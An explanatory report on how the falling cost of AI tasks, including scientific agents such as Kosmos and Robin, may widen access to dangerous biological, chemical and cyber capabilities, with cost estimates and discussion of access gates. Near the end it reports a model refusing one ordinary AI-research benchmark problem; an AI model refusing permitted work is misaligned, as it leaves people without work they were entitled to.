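# How the falling cost of AI tasks changes who can reach dangerous capabilities

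## What is the cost of an AI task, and why might it decide who can do harm?

The cost of an AI task is the money someone spends to run an AI model on one defined piece of work, such as answering an exam question, fixing a software bug or planning an experiment. For work of a given difficulty, this cost has been falling several-fold a year. Most of the consequences are commercial, but some concern security, because AI models can now do part of the thinking behind work that could kill people or cripple computer systems. That thinking used to require years of training or help from someone who had that training.

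If a dangerous task needs expert thinking, and AI makes expert thinking cheap, then more people can attempt the task. Heim and Pilz made an early version of this argument in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They argued that large investors reach a new capability first, and that falling costs then let poorer groups reproduce it, even if the leaders restrict access to their own models.

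Their argument was about training, which means making a model. The longer paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), opens with the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But an actor (a person, group, company or state that might try to use a capability) rarely needs to train anything. If a good enough model is on sale or free to download, the actor pays only for inference, which means running the trained model to get output. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) points out that a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, whereas inference costs money at every use. For most would-be users, the price that matters is therefore the price of inference, which is a far lower barrier than the training cost Heim and Pilz considered.

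### From tokens to the price of a task

Language models take in and produce text in tokens, small units that are often a word or a piece of one. Companies charge by the million tokens and usually ask more for output than for input. On October 6, 2026, the list prices recorded in *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) for a million tokens lay between $0.06 and $10 on the input side and between $0.40 and $50 on the output side. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, write the cost of a query as a simple sum:

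cost = (input price × input tokens) + (output price × output tokens)

Cost per task is the total cost of every call to the model in one attempt at the work. It depends on both the price and the quantity of model use, but newspaper accounts of falling AI prices often give only the price.

Suppose model A charges $10 per million output tokens and model B charges $2. On the same problem, A produces 20,000 tokens and B produces 200,000. Ignoring the cost of input tokens, A's answer costs 20 cents and B's costs 40 cents. B therefore costs twice as much for the task, even though its price per token is a fifth of A's.

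A model with a lower list price can cost more to use. Chen and colleagues ran eight models on nine sets of problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, yet the full workload cost $643 on Gemini and $527 on GPT-5.2. In the first version of the study, the model with the lower list price cost more in 21.8% of comparisons. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports a figure of roughly one in three from a later version with more comparisons.

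A model with a lower price per token can cost more per task, mainly because reasoning models generate long intermediate workings that the user never sees but that companies bill as output. GPT-5.2 and Gemini both solved one contest problem about a lottery in much the same way, but GPT-5.2 used about 500 hidden tokens and Gemini used nearly 12,000. Gemini's answer therefore cost two and a half times as much, despite its lower price per token. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that hidden reasoning made up a median 94.7% of the spending on generated tokens across the runs it examined.

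Agents add a different expense because they work in many rounds, calling tools and looking at the results, and the software sends the model the whole history again at each round. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured this on 500 real software problems. An agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and most of the cost came from input tokens. Two runs on the same problem could differ by as much as thirtyfold in tokens. Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy, which peaked at intermediate cost. In the most expensive runs, the agent often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

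List prices are still useful. When a company cuts all of a model's prices by the same proportion, the cost of a task on that model falls by that proportion too. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the prices of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Some price gaps are also too wide for differences in token use to cancel out. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), which tested scientific prediction, the cheapest setup used 2.6 times as many input tokens per run as OpenAI's Astra at its medium setting but cost about 2% as much. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, a data-analysis task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times the $0.055 it cost with the Chinese model GLM. List prices mislead mostly when the models are fairly close in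 price or when one of them uses unusually many tokens.

### Paying for the failures too

Cost per task covers one attempt, which may fail. Cost per success is the cost per task divided by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If an attempt costs $10 and works 20% of the time, a success costs $10 / 0.2 = $50 on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure for language models. Its formula makes the cost infinite when the chance of success is zero. This matters for misuse because cheaper tokens don't bring anyone closer to doing a piece of work that no available model can do.

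Fifty dollars is an average cost, and an actor who buys exactly five attempts still has about a one in three chance that all five fail (0.8 to the fifth power is about 0.33).

The measure can also rank models differently from their scores. Moon gave several models 30 problems from a 2026 American mathematics contest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents per correct answer, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at 2.5 cents. Terra is the better buy for someone who can check answers and try again, but someone who would lose a month's work to a single wrong answer might sensibly pay nearly nine times as much for Fable 5.

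Checking results can cost much more in a hazardous project than in a mathematics contest. Erol and colleagues' formula counts the money spent on attempts, and when a contest problem has a known answer, checking those attempts costs almost nothing. But suppose that, in the earlier example of a $10 attempt that succeeds one time in five, only a $200 laboratory test can tell a good result from a bad one. Each success then costs, on average, $50 for the AI and $1,000 for the tests. Free inference would save less than 5% of the total.

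Erol and colleagues also compare the models with the cost of hiring a human expert, to measure how much cheaper expert thinking is getting. When buyers could fall back on the expert, a correct answer to a problem from the 2024 edition of the same contest cost $15.33 for a buyer who had only a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and $2.03 for one who had OpenAI's o3-mini. For harmful work, the expert's wage probably understates what a model replaces, because a human expert can refuse the job or call the police.

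### The same work gets cheaper while the best work gets dearer

The price of a fixed capability, meaning a set level of AI performance, is falling fast. Using frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, can still become more expensive.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured how the cost of reaching a given score and the cost of running the best available model changed on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the best model on the same tests rose three- to eighteenfold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives a newer estimate of a thirteenfold fall a year for a fixed score. Gundlach and colleagues explain that the best results can become more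 expensive even as inference, the computation used to run a model, gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small gain in performance takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times what the old one did. Ordinary upgrades can also raise costs, though by less. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites an analysis of real-world use in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 49% to 92% more than its predecessor.

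The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance can fall even when the price per token rises. Epoch AI gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 could reach the same score with about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, but the total cost still fell to roughly a third in eight months.

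The two trends apply to the same capability at different times. When a capability is new, it is at the frontier and few actors can afford to use it much. Then it becomes a fixed capability and its price drops. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a task costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it, $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after, if the fastest measured declines hold. For a small group, that would turn a major expense into a minor one. Governments and companies therefore have to carry out much of their response to a dangerous capability before the price has fallen that far.

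These figures are based on benchmark scores, which Roodman and Bye describe as an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Epoch AI adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere, so a cheap model that matches last year's best on a benchmark may not match it on a long, messy project.

Total spending on AI is a poor guide to the cost of a task. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by the end of November, use was still surging but spending had slowed sharply. Both patterns are compatible with any given task getting cheaper, since customers were buying many more tasks.

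### From a cheap answer to a harmful act

A dangerous capability is, broadly, one that could help its user cause death or damage on a large scale. The usual examples are biological (helping to make or spread something that causes disease), chemical (the same for poisons) and cyber (finding flaws in software and using them to break in). A cyberattack may happen almost entirely on computers, while biological and chemical work requires handling physical materials at some point.

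Causing harm takes more than advice. A person or group has to want to do it, and they need money for more than the AI. They also need materials, equipment and the practical skill to use them, which people mostly acquire by doing. They need a way to test whether the result works, and enough time to do all this without being noticed. Cheaper inference reduces one of their expenses and perhaps makes up for some missing skill. Much of the disagreement about AI and biological risk is about how far skill and materials hold people back, which is an empirical question.

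"More people can do it" can mean that more people can pay for a task, that more attempt it, or that more succeed. A lower price almost by definition increases the number who can pay. It adds attempts only if some of the people who can newly afford the task intend to do harm and the price was what had stopped them. It adds successes only if their attempts get past every other obstacle on the list.

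How much harm a price drop adds depends partly on how often the people who gain access would succeed. Suppose the drop raises the number of people who can afford some capability from 1 million to 100 million, and one person in a million would try to misuse it. Attempts rise from 1 to 100. If the original group succeeds one time in ten, and the newcomers, who have less money and training, succeed one time in a hundred, the expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to about 1.1. Expected harm rises elevenfold, which is much less than the hundredfold rise in access but still alarming. If the newcomers instead cannot succeed at all, because none of them has a laboratory, expected harm doesn't change. People who agree about the price of AI can therefore disagree about the danger. They may also disagree because they have different actors in mind. A state with a weapons program could always afford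 experts, so the fall in price matters mainly for small groups and individuals.

Someone who can pay for an AI task may still have to pass a gate, meaning any control that makes access to a model, a material or a service conditional. For example, a company might check a user's identity before unlocking a model's biological abilities, or a DNA supplier might screen an order and the customer who placed it. A high price also keeps people out, but a gate can exclude them based on who they are and what they are asking for, rather than on their wealth. As prices fall and exclude fewer people, preventing harm depends more on gates. Gates around a model fail once its developer publishes the parameters, because anyone can then download, run and alter it. Heim and Pilz call the resulting spread of capability irreversible. Gates around materials can still work, because a company that sells synthetic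 DNA can refuse a suspicious order whichever model the customer used and however little the advice cost.

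## How fast is the cost of a fixed AI task falling?

In what is probably the most careful estimate so far, Gundlach and colleagues put the fall in the cost of a fixed AI task at a factor of five to ten each year. Other estimates range from about threefold to 900-fold. A task that costs $10,000 today would cost more than $3,000 in a year at the slowest of these rates and about $11 at the fastest.

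### From price lists to a yearly rate

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, publishes the prices companies charge per token, and the Internet Archive keeps old copies of its pages. Gundlach and colleagues used these copies to find the lowest price for each model at various dates between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied each price by the number of tokens the model had used on a standard test to get the cost of running the whole test. A model with a low price per token can therefore still be expensive if it uses many tokens to work out its answers.

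They used three tests. GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions and supplied the most data, 138 prices for 93 models. The others were a practice version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, for which they had only 21 prices. For each test they fitted an equation of this form:

log(cost of the test) = a + b × score + c × date

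The coefficient b measures how much more a better score costs, and c measures how the cost changes over time among models with the same score. If a score of 60% cost $10 one spring and $2 the next, c would correspond to a fivefold yearly fall. With the logarithm, the equation models cost as falling by a steady percentage instead of a steady dollar amount. Because no score can exceed 100%, they also rescaled the scores so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%.

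The main results exclude any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one, since a cost-conscious buyer would have no reason to choose it. Among the remaining models, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on the AIME, a mathematics exam. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, at 2.4 to 11.5 for GPQA Diamond and 5.3 to 25.9 for the AIME. With every model included, the estimates are lower, at 3.8-fold and 7.0-fold a year.

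The evidence for software tasks is much weaker. The central estimate is a 4.7-fold fall in price, but it comes from only 13 data points and its interval runs from 0.68 to 32. A value below one means a price rise, so these data can't rule out that fixing a bug got no cheaper. This uncertainty matters because fixing a bug in a large program is more like an agent's work on a long project than answering exam questions is. Gundlach and colleagues also left out the newer tests designed for agents.

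Prices also fell at very different rates for strong and weak models. The price of models in the highest group of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest group. If dangerous capabilities first appear in the strongest models, the average rate may understate how quickly those capabilities become affordable. But high scores have a shorter price history, and the first model to reach a score is often expensive, so part of the 31-fold rate may reflect an unusually high starting price.

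### Why other estimates run higher or lower

The fastest price declines come from a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI. Its researchers took scores that notable models had reached on six tests and fitted a trend to the lowest price of matching each score over time. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 the small model Phi 4 beat its GPQA Diamond score at $0.12. The fitted trend shows the price of reaching that score falling 40-fold a year. Across all the tests and scores, the rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

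No price in those data fell 900-fold, even over the full three years. The steepest series tracks the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, which fell 62-fold in seven months, from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12 that December. That series rests on four models. The line Epoch AI fitted through their prices falls slightly less steeply, and extending it to a full year gives roughly 900-fold. Measured over longer periods, prices fall more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 600-fold drop from GPT-3's price in June 2020 to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, or about fourfold a year. That rate understates the fall for a fixed task because it ignores how much better the newer model is.

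Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for getting a lower rate than Epoch AI. They priced whole tests instead of tokens, they skipped an early period that may have been unusually fast, and they had almost ten times as many models per test. Epoch AI's own checks suggest that the first reason is weak. It had left out reasoning models, which produce the longest hidden workings, and in the six trends where it could compare the two measures, the cost of the whole test fell at a similar rate to the token price, with the largest gap being 200-fold against 400-fold. The early period doesn't explain much either, because Epoch AI's median rate rose from 50-fold to 200-fold when it dropped all data from before January 2024. The remaining explanations are Epoch AI's small number of models, its short data series and perhaps a slowdown during 2025, most of which came after its data end.

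Erol and colleagues tracked the cost per success between May 2024 and February 2025. It halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition-level problems, and every 7.1 months on the 2024 AIME, or yearly falls of about 24-fold and threefold. Another study finds a nearly twelvefold fall on AIME problems, which suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the method. Erol and colleagues used a human expert's fee wherever hiring the expert was cheaper than using a model. They also fitted a curve that levels off at a floor, so their halving times describe only the part of the cost above that floor. On grade-school arithmetic and knowledge questions, the cost dropped sharply with the first few models and then flattened.

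Costs have fallen faster on coding tests. On WeirdML, which has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between 2023 and 2025, or 64-fold a year. On Aider Polyglot, which has 225 programming exercises, it halved every 1 to 2.5 months, depending on how one fits the line. Both rates are for whole tasks, which is further evidence that the choice between measuring cost per token and cost per task can't explain most of the disagreement. The choice of models probably matters more. The coding figures follow the cheapest model that reaches each score, while Gundlach and colleagues' main regression uses every model that offered a new combination of price and score.

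The newest estimate is also among the lowest. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that the price of a token fell 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold, with capability, speed and several other features held constant. It used weekly data from February 2024 to October 2026 from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Its price index gives more weight to the models customers used most, so it tracks what customers paid rather than the lowest price available. The index also leaves out any savings from models that need fewer tokens for the same task.

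| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model above a set score | Nov 2021 – Feb 2025 | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
| WeirdML | Whole coding tasks, cheapest model above a set score | 2023 – 2025 | About 64-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | Correct answers, with a human expert as fallback | May 2024 – Feb 2025 | 3-fold (AIME), 24-fold (MATH-500) |
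| Gundlach and colleagues | Whole tests, competitive models only | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | 5- to 12-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tokens, weighted by use | Feb 2024 – Oct 2026 | 3.4-fold |

For misuse, the price of the cheapest adequate model matters more than the average price, because someone who wants a single result has little reason to pay for speed or a familiar brand. That favors the higher figures in the table, although the highest depend on short data series. A five- to tenfold decline is a reasonable central range, and Roodman and Bye's thirteenfold estimate is not far above it.

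For anyone planning a response, the remaining disagreement over the rate makes a difference of a couple of years. A hundredfold fall, which would turn a $10,000 task into a $100 one, takes two years if costs fall tenfold a year, just under three at fivefold and nearly four at 3.4-fold. At Epoch AI's median rate, it would take 14 months.

### What makes a task cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the fall to better algorithms, cheaper chips and competition. To separate these causes, they looked at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Any company can host these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of computing. The cost of achieving a given score on GPQA Diamond with open-weight models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Cheaper chips account for a factor of about 1.4, and they estimate that better algorithms, broadly defined to include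 improvements in training data and model design, account for the remaining factor of 3.2.

The paper treats the gap between how fast prices fall for closed and open models as the effect of competition on profit margins. Its published rates for all models and for open models suggest that this gap is a factor of only about 1.2 on GPQA Diamond but 2.5 on the AIME. It estimates that better algorithms cut costs roughly threefold a year on both tests.

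That threefold figure depends on counting only the competitive models. When every open-weight model is included, algorithms contribute nothing measurable on GPQA Diamond and a little under twofold on the AIME. Hardware may also account for more of the fall in cost than the 1.4 figure implies. That figure matches other measures of chip prices (the dashboard Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the gain in performance per dollar at 49% a year), but chips can improve more at running agents than they do in raw speed. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

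Much of the algorithmic gain comes from getting the same performance out of smaller models. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes (*LLM-as-Jev*, 2026), so one with a tenth of the parameters needs about a tenth of the computing. Developers can train a small model to imitate the worked solutions of a large one, a method called distillation. The small model doesn't have to discover the reasoning, and it can end up nearly as good as the large one on the tasks it has practiced. A mixture-of-experts model is split into parts and uses only some of them for each token. Among the open-weight models that Gundlach and colleagues studied, this design offered the best value at moderate and high budgets.

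Shorter reasoning also saves money. The savings can be large because a model generates its reasoning one token at a time, and each step has to wait for the chip to fetch data from memory. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI notes that Anthropic substantially cut the length of Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

Better serving software reduces that waiting. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than writing them one by one. For every new token, the model also reads a stored record of the text so far. Other methods pack this record more tightly into the chip's memory or move parts of it to cheaper memory.

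A model can also lower the cost of a correct answer by failing less often. To estimate how much each type of model had reduced the cost, Erol and colleagues removed that type from their data and recalculated the lowest cost. On the AIME, reasoning models had cut the cost of a correct answer by 81%, despite their higher prices, while small, cheap models had cut it by 0.2%. On simple addition, small models accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, a popular way of raising accuracy, did not lower the cost on any of the six tests.

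### Why the best results keep getting dearer

The price of a record score has risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that it rose threefold to eighteenfold a year, but their estimate comes from few models. Only seven set a record on GPQA Diamond during the period they studied, and five on each of the other tests. A rise is still plausible, since in 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

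Higher spending contributed more to progress on some tests than on others. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant, and models below a fixed budget had nearly stopped improving. A tight budget made much less difference on the AIME and the software problems. The researchers suggest this may be because mathematics and coding benefited more from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and receives a reward for success. Such training can improve a model without directly raising the cost of using it.

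In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord raised a related worry. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. These horizons have grown exponentially, and Ord asked whether costs had grown even faster. He used a METR chart of performance against spending to calculate what an agent costs per hour of human work it replaces.

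At their cheapest, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5's hourly cost rose from about $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He also warned that the chart covered few models and that the OpenAI prices, which account for much of the pattern, seemed to be rough estimates.

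His method probably overstates the cost of an ordinary task. The chart shows the most an agent could spend on any one task, and a few successes on very long tasks can raise both that limit and the measured horizon. Dividing the limit by the horizon then gives a high hourly rate even if most tasks cost little. In METR's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of about $1.29, while the chart implies a budget of more than $10. Across successive models, successful runs near the time horizon have cost roughly 3% of what a human would charge, with no upward trend. That figure is somewhat too low, because agents are more likely to succeed on cheap tasks. Still, it suggests that the cost of running agents has grown mainly because the tasks have become longer.

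In another essay, Ord argued that the expense would last. He wrote that reinforcement learning works largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well, which makes every later use of the model cost more. He also estimated from OpenAI's published charts that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match what 100 times more inference achieves. If so, developers would have to keep using more inference to make progress.

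Denain replied in February 2026, agreeing that harder tasks often need longer outputs and that the first users pay heavily for them. But Ord had compared models that were each the best available at release, which can't show how cheap an old achievement later becomes. Denain's counterexample was the FrontierMath result described earlier, in which the cost of a 27% score fell to about a third in eight months, or about fivefold a year. GPT-5.2 matched the score at its low reasoning setting, whereas o4-mini had needed its high one.

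Denain also doubted the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's charts had no numbers on their horizontal axes, which showed the amount of computing, and the estimate relied on a handful of points. In a separate study of reinforcement learning, at a much smaller scale, a better training method more than doubled the improvement from each increase in computing.

Ord and Denain agree that a capability may be very expensive at first and that its price will then fall. They disagree about how long it will stay expensive. Denain expects the price to fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year, but he thinks the decline could slow, because models below some size may not work well as general agents no matter how developers train them.

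### Tuned tests and promotional prices

All these rates apply to real work only if a cheap model can do the same work as an expensive one with the same score. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers sometimes train on test questions by accident, or use what they know about a test to guide training, and that this seemed to have become more common since 2024. A small model trained this way gets a high score for its price but does worse on other work than the score suggests. Denain considers Epoch AI's 9- to 900-fold range especially vulnerable to this problem, and he doesn't treat it as good evidence for the cost of reasoning models. Distilled models are also brittle, which adds to the problem on long projects, where one unnoticed mistake can spoil the steps that follow. The cost of such projects is therefore probably falling more slowly than the cost of a given test score, though nobody has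 measured how much more slowly.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) provides some recent evidence from outside question-and-answer tests. AI models controlled robots through tasks divided into smaller steps. The lowest average cost per completed step, counting money spent on failures, fell from $2.36 with a model released on July 9 to $0.38 with one released on September 2. The fitted trend halves the cost every 23 days, which would be a more than 50,000-fold drop in a year, so it is useless as a forecast. The study also did not hold performance fixed. The best performer cost $0.97 per step, about two and a half times as much as the cheapest model.

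Prices may also mislead because a company can sell below cost to win customers. *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (Martindale, 2026) attributes several well-publicized price cuts in the second half of 2026 to competition, and the 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna fits that account. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. OpenAI also cut the price of its larger GPT-5.6 Sol in August, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (2026). Sol had launched at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. But *LLM-as-Jev* describes Sol's October price as a promotion, guaranteed only until November 21.

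Cuts like these explain little of the long-run trend. Zhang and colleagues found that companies rarely change the price of a model after releasing it. When they followed the same models from week to week and gave more weight to the heavily used ones, prices rose by about 11% a year, because two popular models had launched at promotional prices that their developers later raised. The market gets cheaper mainly because new models offer more for the same money. Most models also kept the same price in the most recent records. In overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026), a daily count of listed prices, 309 of 374 paid models did not change price all month, and the others had 129 cuts and 123 rises between them.

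If investors are subsidizing AI prices, some of the fall could reverse. Epoch AI looked in 2025 at whether shrinking profit margins had driven the decline and found no clear evidence either way. Open-weight models limit how far prices could rise again, since any hosting company can offer them at little more than the cost of the computing. A temporary discount is also less of a problem for a malicious actor who needs a piece of work done once, and can buy it before prices rise, than for a business that has to know what its AI will cost next year.

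## What do scientific agents cost to run, and how much of a project's cost do they remove?

A scientific agent is an AI model with tools and instructions that let it carry out many steps of research on its own. In November 2025, Edison Scientific began selling one called Kosmos for $200 a run, and early users estimated that a run did about six months of a scientist's work. Most laboratory projects cost far more than $200 because they require materials, instruments and people to handle them. Cheaper inference makes such a project much cheaper only if inference is a large part of its cost or the agent replaces expensive work.

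### How a scientific agent works

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs other software to turn some of that text into actions, such as searching a database of papers or running code, and to return the results to the model for the next round. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, divides this work into five roles in its benchmark for AI scientists. An explorer makes the first observations, a theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a director picks the most useful experiment or ends the project, and a technician carries out the chosen experiment. A chronicler condenses old records when they get too long for the model to take in at once.

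Robin, an agent from the San Francisco research organization FutureHouse, went through the loop in a search for existing drugs that might treat a common cause of blindness. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues describe the steps in *Robin* (2025). Given the name of the disease, Robin wrote general questions about it and sent them to a literature-search agent. It used the answers to list ten possible causes, each with a laboratory test that could show whether a drug helped. A second model compared these proposals in pairs, and Robin ranked them by the results. It then searched the literature on the top-ranked test and proposed 30 drugs. People selected five from the top of the list, tested them and uploaded the measurements, which a data-analysis agent interpreted by writing and running code. Robin used the findings to propose a follow-up experiment and a new list of drugs. The best performer on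 the second list was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

Kosmos, Robin's successor, works on existing data. A scientist supplies a data set and a broad goal. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten literature searches and data analyses, adds summaries of the results to a shared record, and uses that record to choose the next cycle's tasks. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, report that the system can repeat these cycles for 12 hours. It then produces three or four reports in which each statement cites a paper or a piece of code.

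Google's Co-Scientist covers less of the research cycle. Its agents generate, criticize and rank hypotheses in a tournament, according to the trade magazine Clinical Laboratory International, but Mitchener and colleagues note that it doesn't perform or analyze experiments. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes Biomni as a more general biomedical agent that coordinates retrieval, coding and other tools across many kinds of task. Nature Asia reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin both expect a scientist to stay involved.

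### What the money covers

Kosmos has the clearest price. In its announcement, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) called $200 a run "heavily discounted", so the true cost may be higher. Edison Scientific later offered 650 credits for $200 a month. If a run still took 200 credits, as it did at launch, it would cost about $62. Edison Scientific explains that the agent's code runs on virtual computers that need a lot of memory and typically a graphics chip, so the price has to cover more than tokens.

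In an average run, the agent reads 1,500 papers and carries out 166 data analyses. Mitchener and colleagues assumed that a scientist would need 15 minutes for a paper and two hours for an analysis, or about 700 hours (four months) in total. They also asked the scientists who had supplied the research questions how long the findings would have taken them, and seven answers averaged just over six months. Both estimates are rough. The first counts everything the agent did, including reading that a person might have skipped, and the second is based on guesses from a few early users. But even if the work would take a researcher only 70 hours, a tenth of the lower estimate, that time would cost much more than $200.

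The price does not include collecting the data. In one test, Kosmos reanalyzed measurements from the brains of 17 mice and reached the same main finding as the original scientists, who had already paid for the animals, the treatment and the measurements.

The $200 price of a Kosmos run does not include checking its results. Expert reviewers judged 79.4% of 102 statements from three Kosmos reports to be accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 57.9% for statements that combined evidence into an interpretation. If a conclusion depended on three such interpretations, and their errors were independent, all three would be accurate about one time in five (0.579 cubed is 0.19). Rodriques and Hinks write that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and that they often run it several times on the same goal. Each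 extra run costs another $200, while following a false lead in the laboratory can cost thousands of dollars.

*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025 preprint) doesn't give the cost of the model calls or the laboratory work, but it reports that a small team went from the idea for the system to a submitted paper in two and a half months. FutureHouse has published the code, so another user would pay for inference and laboratory work. People did all the physical work, and experts had to write careful instructions for the data-analysis agent. Even with those instructions, the agent found that ripasudil increased the measured effect 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both results favor the drug, but the gap matters when deciding how much to spend on the next experiment.

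OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory in Boston, also automated much of the physical work in their search for a cheaper mixture for making proteins outside living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how GPT-5 designed batches of reactions, software rejected designs that the robots could not carry out, and the robots ran the rest and returned the measurements to GPT-5. The companies tested 36,000 mixtures in six months. The best one produced a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

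Those prices are for the protein. The paper's results and discussion don't give the total cost of the project or the cost of using GPT-5. Smith and colleagues write that reagents and consumables, rather than personnel, dominate the cost of experiments in automated laboratories, and OpenAI calls reagents the limiting factor at that scale. This is plausible for the cost of one more batch but hardly for the whole project, since the paper has about 50 authors and Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols, prepared and loaded the materials, and improved two of the main ingredients partway through. The liquids may have been fairly cheap. Four copies of each of the 36,000 mixtures add up to roughly three liters, which would cost about $5,000 at the previous record mixture's price of $1,676 a liter, though GPT-5's early attempts may have cost more.

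A customer can also buy the laboratory work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a project in which Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, and two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested them. Designs worked for 14 of the targets. Someone who works this way doesn't need a laboratory but does need suppliers willing to fill the order.

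Some reported savings are relative to other AI systems, so they don't measure reductions in human costs. *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, for example, cites an 84% cost reduction for a system called Agent Laboratory compared with earlier autonomous AI systems.

### Agents that need fewer experiments

An agent that chooses its experiments well can run fewer of them. The best measurement of this skill comes from AI research, where an experiment means running code on a chip. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The models could only design experiments and interpret the results. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried out the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human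 experts worked through the same coding agent under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each problem was the baseline.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), based on seven of the eight problems because it refused one. At that efficiency, a model would need about 17 hours of chip time to reach a score that took an expert 40. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Part of the skill may be foresight, because a researcher who can predict a result does not have to run the experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random noise.

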